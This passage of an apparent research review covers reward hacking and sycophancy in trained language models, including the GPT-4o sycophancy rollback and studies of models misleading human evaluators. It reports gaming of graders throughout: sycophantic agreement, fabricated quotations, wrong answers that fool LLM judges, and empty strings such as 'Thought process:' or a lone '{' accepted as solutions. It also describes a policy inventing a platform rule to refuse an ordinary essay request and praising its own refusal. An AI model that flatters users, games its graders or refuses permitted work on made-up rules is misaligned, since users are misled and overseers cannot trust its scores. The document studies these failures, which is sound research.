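In the example with strong optimisation, the penalty is 0.86 points, which returns the share of agreeing answers to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty yields the policy closest to the ordinary result of RLHF among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one. They have not tried it in training. It requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy that the starting policy already had.

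Most sycophancy may arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with three benchmarks, which gave nine comparisons. After the models had learned to follow instructions from examples, but before preference training, their scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one of the models, OLMo 3, echoing of users' opinions increased more in a later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

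These results show that sycophancy is not always a reward exploit. A model can learn it by imitating examples, and a reward that barely discourages it will not remove it. The results do not refute the theory, because the three developers trained their language models directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained two copies of a small model by GRPO. An LLM judge scored one copy using a rubric that stressed the value and the other using a rubric that stressed its opposite. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

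After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The difference is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes the change to too much focus on short-term feedback.

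OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

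Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

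The user trial could not have settled the matter because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which can improve when users enjoy flattery. The thumbs ratings had also served as a reward in training, so they were not an independent check. The people who gave those ratings had also written the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the strongest bias.

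The release was complete on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

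### Sycophancy in 2026 models

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared how many considerations 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, each offered for and against a decision a person was already leaning towards. Every model offered more in favour. Newer models were neither more nor less sycophantic than older ones.

This measure doesn't account for whether the answer the person leaned toward was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

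Averages can also hide the cases where a model is most sycophantic. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far a user's opinion shifted the verdicts of ten models on short cases. When a model's repeated verdicts on a case had been almost evenly split, a fairly confident opinion shifted them by about 40 percentage points more than when the model had been consistent. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 points even on cases it had judged consistently, while Claude Opus 5 did not shift on either kind. Most test cases were clear, so the average understates the shift when someone asks for advice on a close decision.

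### Good service or exploit

No one lost anything of value when Baker and colleagues enclosed their hide-and-seek arena, because nobody wanted hiders to run away forever. Reward models, by contrast, learn from people to score long or agreeable answers highly, and many users like such answers too. An answer that exploits this preference looks like good service, and the user may even ask for more. Yang and colleagues point out that developers also tend to benefit when sycophantic models keep users engaged.

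Length, agreement and warmth often serve the user well. A longer answer can be more informative, a user's claim can be true, and a person in distress may need warmth before advice. Removing every reward for length and agreement would therefore make the model worse. To identify the exploit, researchers have to vary the suspected feature while holding answer quality fixed, or compare cases where the feature is appropriate with cases where it isn't.

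The trade-off between length and quality is easiest to measure in mathematics, where Fein and colleagues could nearly triple the length of an answer without changing whether it was correct. They acknowledge that it is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where extra words can add substance.

Researchers can't tell whether agreement is sycophantic without knowing whether the user is right, and some benchmarks don't account for this. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that separates justified changes of mind from capitulation, examined 40 answers that an earlier test, SycEval, had flagged as sycophantic, and found that nine were valid corrections. Another test, ELEPHANT, counts warm or hedged replies as sycophantic even when warmth is appropriate. Yang and colleagues used both tests, so some of the sycophancy they found before preference training may have been ordinary politeness.

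Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their distinction to three public sets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

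However, the datasets differ sharply on moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers judged invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the margin was −2.3 points. This fits the conjecture that people judge answers to their own prompts more leniently, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

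A reward model can learn to favor sycophancy even when raters make no mistakes. If most users in the data are right, accurate responses usually agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. The policy could then earn reward by agreeing with users who are wrong.

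## Wrong answers that convince the grader

Padded and agreeable answers earn reward because many people like them. A wrong answer can also earn reward when a grader checks for errors and misses one. An agent can mislead graders without language, as the simulated robot hand did by positioning itself so that it seemed to grasp a ball.

### The hand in front of the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's choices between clips could replace a reward written in code. The method resembles RLHF, except that people kept comparing new clips while the agent trained. The reward model scored everything the agent did, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices. These took a person less than an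 hour, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of experience.

The hand could fool its raters because they saw the scene from only one angle, and hovering in front of the ball is much easier than gripping it. Whenever a rater preferred a clip of hovering, the reward model learned to score hovering higher, including in the behaviour nobody watched.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, though it gives no success rates for the hand. The raters and the learning algorithm stayed the same. The lines gave the raters the one piece of information that separates a real grasp from a fake one, which the researchers could supply because they knew what was missing.

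### Arguments and programs that mislead people

People who check a long argument or a program in a few minutes also work from partial information. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often such people approve a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained with RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had a check that the evaluators couldn't see. Several people without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

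For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model, which had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitates human reviewers, who in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the reviewers themselves.

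Then 35 experienced readers judged the arguments, with three minutes and the full passage for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option of running them. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The answers had become hardly any more accurate, but people approved them more often:

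| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing between two options. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the rise. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

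The reading models invented evidence before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. One argument supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

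Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on testing. In one example, only the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests, even though it passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier program passed 58.3%.

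Wen and colleagues present all this as a result of standard RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagree in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* During training, the program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged that nearly nine out of ten shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. Neither the policy nor its grader usually had enough information to identify the right option, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

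The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the grader, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model could not learn the task, but it may not fully explain why accuracy fell. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments.

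In their reply, Wen and colleagues point out that many training programs shorten long inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long document. Such reviewers exist, but readers of the original paper could not have known that the set-up imitated them.

The evaluators had the passage and still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers, so the criticism doesn't affect that finding. It does change the explanation of how the models became persuasive. The reading experiments show what a policy learns when its grader cannot see the evidence, much like the raters who could not see depth. They provide little evidence about RLHF with a well-informed grader. The objection applies less to the programming result because the reward there still came from running the program, even though the training code also cut off roughly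 30% of the problem descriptions.

### Solutions that mislead LLM judges

A grader can have all the information it needs and still accept wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In each training round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without a reference solution. Training then made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones.

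After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy, measured by a hidden comparison with the reference answers, barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control experiment, Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the reference answers. The pass rate then rose no faster than accuracy, so the inflated pass rate in the first experiment came from the judge's mistakes, not the training method.

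The size of the inflation follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let *A* be the policy's accuracy, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

$$\text{pass rate} = A\,(1 - FNR) + (1 - A)\,FPR$$

Subtracting *A* from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

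$$\text{gap} = (1 - A)\,FPR - A\,FNR$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In one of the three training runs, the share of wrong answers accepted then rose to 90.6%, while the share of right answers rejected was 3.5%. Accuracy in that run was 20.2%, so the gap was 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The average gap over the three runs was 0.735. Almost all of the increase comes from the first term, because the policy made about as many mistakes as before but the judge caught fewer of them.

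The gap cannot exceed 1 − *A*, even if the judge accepts every answer, so an accurate policy leaves little room for inflation. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it started with an accuracy of 84%, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On a set of factual questions where the model was 89% accurate, the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the experiment with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave few of them.

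The answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that fooled it before training. They were neatly structured and contained arithmetic errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which also trained policies against LLM judges on school mathematics, likewise found that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions.

Zhou showed the same answers to judges not used in training. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen model more than three times the policy's size. Zhou also tried an ensemble that accepts an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it. It passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average.

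The ensemble accepted 44% of wrong answers before any training, so much of its failure comes from three weak judges rather than anything the policy learned. But training also created new errors that all three missed. On 255 problems, the ensemble accepted a wrong answer after training but would not have accepted the answer given before training. On 117 of these, none of the three judges had accepted the earlier answer.

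Requiring judges to agree helps only if at least one of them rejects the wrong answer. Zhou's judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. They jointly accepted 581, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. When the ensemble supplied the reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a fourth judge outside the ensemble rose from 56% to 85%. Earlier work that Zhou cites found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

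### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer when in doubt did not help much. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which the judge could still see throughout. The share of wrong answers it accepted dropped to 1.2%.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the share of problems it gets wrong, which was about 7% here. The judge told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times this limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its own solution.

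Zhou also used an independent judge as the training reward. This judge solved each math problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. In three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the exploit, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the experimental design. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 20% as a policy, where it had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. In a coding experiment, Zhou used the judge's verdict to select the best of 16 programs. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

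The method also requires a final answer that a program can compare, which essays and advice lack. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs, so whether a policy finds this exploit depends partly on chance.

### Empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge only had to compare each answer with a reference solution, which should be easy. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write short phrases that announce a solution and then stop, and the judge kept marking them as correct.

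The researchers collected ten strings without content, some of them openings like these and others only punctuation, and tested them on other judges. On a benchmark of questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Larger models were not necessarily harder to fool, since the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters accepted only 9%. Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably reduce false acceptances, but leaving the question out of its instructions did.

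These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer judges still have the flaw. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one accepted a lone "{". They predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will learn to exploit during training, based on how often the policy already produces the string that exploits the flaw and how often the judge accepts it.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge with more training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence, usually a statement of the approach, and labelled it wrong. After training on the old and new examples together, two judges accepted the ten strings at most 0.2% of the time on the multi-subject benchmark, although none of the strings had appeared in the new examples. On a set of open-ended questions, the larger judge still accepted some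 of them about 5% of the time. The smaller judge agreed with human verdicts on real answers as closely as before, so it had not simply become stricter.

This result is much better than any ensemble achieved against Zhou's wrong solutions. But the test strings were fixed, and a policy in training would keep trying new ones.

### Praise addressed to the grader

An answer can also contain claims about its own merit. *ACES* (2023) describes a system that tries to fill an archive with programming puzzles for every combination of ten skills. The system prompts a language model for a puzzle that requires a certain combination, such as recursion and string manipulation. A second model labels the skills the puzzle requires, and the system files the puzzle under these labels. It later shows some of the stored puzzles to the first model as examples.

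In early experiments, the first model wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills, whether or not the code used them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the second model copied its labels from these descriptions, and most places in the archive were filled. Judged by the number of filled places, the puzzles would have seemed varied.

This is grader flattery, but it may have needed no trial and error. A model asked for a puzzle about recursion will naturally write a comment that mentions recursion. The system did not train the model on the labels, although mislabelled puzzles could spread by serving as examples. The designers fixed the problem by having the puzzle described separately, without any mention of the requested skills, so the claims no longer reached the grader and it had to rely on the code.

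Removing the claims is harder when the whole answer is text for the grader to read. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, and the researchers used the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

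With the judges that scored directly, the policies came close to the maximum reward while the large model's scores eventually fell, as usually happens. Bigger judges only delayed the fall. The reasoning judges seemed to solve this problem, because the large model's scores rose along with the reward, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When asked for an essay about habits worth changing, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. It also invented a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected. They rewrote the large judge's instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge kept giving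 the answers high scores.

The answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, this small policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

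The exploit did not appear in every case. Policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the large model's reasoning, the policies exploited only the judge that rewarded them. The small judges may therefore have learned the large model's blind spots along with its reasoning. This cannot fully explain the exploit, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

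### Glitches and plausible errors

Empty answers resemble the glitches that game agents found in simulators. They have nothing to do with the task, and anyone who sees one can tell that something is wrong. Whether they work also depends on the grader, as the range from 66% to less than 1% shows. A targeted fix can block most of them at once, even if nobody knows why a judge accepts a colon as a solution.

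A similar case occurred in a search for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Samvelyan, who also worked on the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the search drifted towards strange prompts that led the scoring classifier to mark safe answers as unsafe. The collection filled up with prompts that did not work. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers, which was more robust.

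Plausible wrong answers have no counterpart among the simulator bugs. Box surfing would stop working if the simulator let agents push themselves along only while touching the ground. Zhou's wrong solutions fooled judges from three companies, and each contained a different mistake, so they shared no string that could be added to a list of bad examples. The judges probably all rely on the same signs of quality, such as clear structure and consistent reasoning, which accompany correctness in ordinary answers. Training against a judge produces answers that have these signs but are wrong, and any grader that relies on the signs will accept them too.

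The invented refusals combine features of both. They are as absurd as a burning boat, yet they worked on judges that were not used in training. An exploit can therefore transfer between language models without being plausible to people. Reading a few answers was enough to expose the refusals, but it would have helped less with the arguments in the reading task. Wen and colleagues' evaluators read those arguments with the passage available and still approved most of the wrong ones.

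## How an agent comes to find an exploit

A judge that accepts a lone "{" as a solution does no damage as long as the policy never writes one. Training reinforces a behaviour only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it. This applies to a boat in a lagoon as much as to a chatbot, so the same two quantities describe how either finds an exploit. One is propensity, which is how often the policy produces the behaviour before any reward for it. The other is the acceptance rate, which is how often the grader rewards the behaviour when it occurs. Lyu and colleagues multiply both by *N*, the number of answers the policy writes in one training step, and call the result exposure:

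$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. If either rate is zero, the policy cannot learn the exploit.

Games usually reward nearly every attempt at an exploit, because a score counter adds points every time an agent hits a target. Whether a game agent finds a flaw therefore depends mostly on how likely it is to try the behavior that exploits it.

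### Random moves and rewarded steps

An untrained game agent usually moves at random. Suppose it has 18 possible actions and an exploit requires three particular moves in a row. The chance of making them on any one attempt is 1 in 18³, or 1 in 5,832. A simulator that runs 10,000 attempts a second will produce the sequence once or twice a second. If the exploit requires ten particular moves, the chance is 1 in 3.6 trillion, and the same simulator will need about 11 years.

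If the game instead rewards each correct move, the agent can learn the moves one at a time. It needs about 18 attempts to find the first move, another 18 to find the second, and so on, or about 180 for all ten. Real training is slower, because one success is not enough for the agent to repeat a move reliably, but the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

Many game exploits consist of steps that are rewarded separately, partly because an agent can find such exploits one step at a time. In CoastRunners, the agent earned points for each target its boat hit, so it did not have to discover the whole circular route at once. A flaw that yields reward only after a long sequence of unrewarded actions can go unnoticed because no agent ever reaches it.

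An agent that starts by acting at random may not learn even a simple task. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, a player facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive time steps to get one log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance that a random policy does this at 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. When they trained an agent from a random start, it never learned to collect logs reliably.

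### Habits learned from text

A language model has far more actions to choose from than a game agent. If it chose at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce any given three-token phrase about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But it has already learned from human text which words tend to follow which, so it does not start by choosing at random.

Suppose a model begins 40% of its answers with "Thought", continues with "process:" in half of those, and stops there in a fifth of those cases. So 4% of its answers are the empty answer "Thought process:". If the model writes 256 answers per training step and the judge accepts this one 60% of the time, the model is rewarded for the exploit about 6 times per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.6). It can find the exploit without any reward for intermediate steps. Each reward also makes the model more likely to write the empty answer again.

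Other exploits need even less searching. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, about half of the untrained policy's test answers were errors that the judge accepted. If the training problems were similar, the first round rewarded about 260 errors. Such a policy doesn't have to discover the exploit, because it already makes mistakes that convince the judge. Language models don't have to discover flattery either, because it is common in the human writing they learn from.

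### Which flaw a model exploits first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts what happens in training. They chose 14 patterns that can fool a judge, including lone symbols, bare claims that the answer is correct and fake system notices. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 of its own correct answers to mathematics problems, with some answers replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated these percentages among them, so that every pattern was rare in one policy and common in another while the judges stayed the same.

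They then measured each policy's propensity for every pattern and each judge's acceptance rate on 471 problems, and recorded their predictions. The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps, with a judge as the only reward. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with the three policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more tested three other judges on the hard problems, and three used a policy without any planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that contained it and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

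The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither of these two factors.

Acceptance alone is a better guide than these counts suggest. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the first four judges, the exploited pattern has the higher acceptance rate about 94% of the time and the higher exposure about 97% of the time. Exposure is better mainly for identifying which pattern comes first.

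A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's normal answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was right on only 93.3%, but it accepted the patterns less often, and a policy exploited it in one run of three. Another judge, the recent Qwen3.6-35B, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost none of the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy that seldom wrote "{" would not exploit this judge.

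The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect in real data. The researchers therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In one pair, the judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time, but the policy wrote the first about four to six times as often. In another, the policy wrote the first pattern somewhat less often than the second, but the judge accepted the first pattern three times as often. The first pattern won in both of these pairs, and the pattern with higher exposure won in all six tests.

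Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the number of steps before the first exploitation was about 280 divided by the exposure, so the policy in the "Thought process:" example should start to exploit its judge at around step 45. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began about a third earlier than this rule predicted.

These predictions concern only the first exploit. In one run, "{" began to spread rapidly at step 40, but "Thought process:" did the same at step 50 and had replaced "{" by the end. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often (86% against 69%). Once most answers in a group are copies of one exploit, a policy can gain only by switching to one that the judge accepts more reliably.

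Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited before, the policy exploited the same pattern as before. When the rule blocked the previously exploited pattern, the policy exploited another one, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none.

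### Why hard problems matter

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy set.

The reason is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts few of the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of eight answers, the advantage of each accepted one is

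$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted almost two thirds of the answers to easy problems, so the advantage there was only about 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore affected the policy about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

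Rejected copies of an exploit lower its probability, so a pattern becomes more likely only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. For example, an empty answer that is accepted 60% of the time quickly becomes more likely on hard problems, where the average acceptance rate is about 20%. On easy problems, where the average is about 64%, it slowly becomes less likely, even with the same exposure. Lyu and colleagues saw patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 stay flat on easy problems. The wrong prediction in the fourth masked run has a similar explanation, since the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the average answer (30% versus 26%).

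The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference in advantage. But the difference remained among problems from a single source.

### When the habit is missing

The study's one large limitation is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. Of 174,760 answers from the original model, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03 per step. The winning patterns in the main runs had received at least 234 rewards before exploitation began, which would take more than 8,000 steps at this rate. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

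The experiment therefore shows which of several available habits training will amplify, but not where a policy gets them. In the work by Zhao and colleagues, a policy's answers shrank to empty openers that no one had planted, so a habit's natural propensity is sometimes high enough for training to amplify it. The evidence for the formula comes from one small model and mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

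EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had the same difficulty with programming tasks. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of flawed checks, which range from accepting any program with a certain comment to letting the program alter its own test inputs. A model could work out each flaw from hints in the problem descriptions. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

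Exploitation was measured as the difference between the reward from the flawed check and the reward from a secure one. In the run shown, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of the difference came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed check missed, so even this measure overstates the exploitation.

Lack of ability does not fully explain the slow learning. EleutherAI also fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. Qwen 3 32B found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them, but used fewer than 5% otherwise. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B also found about 35% when asked, but used about 25% unprompted. So two models can be about equally able to find exploits but differ at least fivefold in how often they use them unprompted. Only the unprompted rate counts towards exposure in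 ordinary training.

### Game agents with human knowledge

If different starting points explain why game agents and language models find different exploits, then game agents with some human knowledge should find exploits that other game agents miss. Two experiments gave game agents such knowledge, one through the reward and the other through the policy.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack. The game displays short messages, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. They had the language model Llama 2 choose the better message from each of many pairs. They then trained a reward model on these choices, much as in RLHF, and added the reward model's score to the game's own reward. To discourage agents from triggering the same message repeatedly, they reduced its reward each time it appeared in an episode. The policy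 contained no language model and started from scratch.

In one task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The game gives 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. With the added reward, the agents succeeded about 30% of the time (Dharna and colleagues report 40%).

The researchers watched the agents play and saw that the agents almost never left the first level. Instead, the agents waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made their character hallucinate and see monsters' appearances change. They then stayed close to another monster without attacking it, even if it attacked them, until it looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success used the monster's appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

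The flaw had been there for every agent that attempted the task, so the acceptance rate had not changed, but the propensity had. An agent must survive thousands of turns before it gets the chance to eat a yellow mold, and the task's own reward doesn't help it do that. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the exploit. Llama 2's preferences added rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as opening doors and winning fights. Llama 2 only compared pairs of messages, so it could not have proposed the whole plan.

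Those steps can lead to different behaviour. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt without much changing its meaning, the agents went down into the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The check still had the same flaw, but the new rewards made another route easier to learn. The researchers call the exploit "misalignment by composition" because it appeared only when they combined two rewards that had each led to acceptable behaviour on their own.

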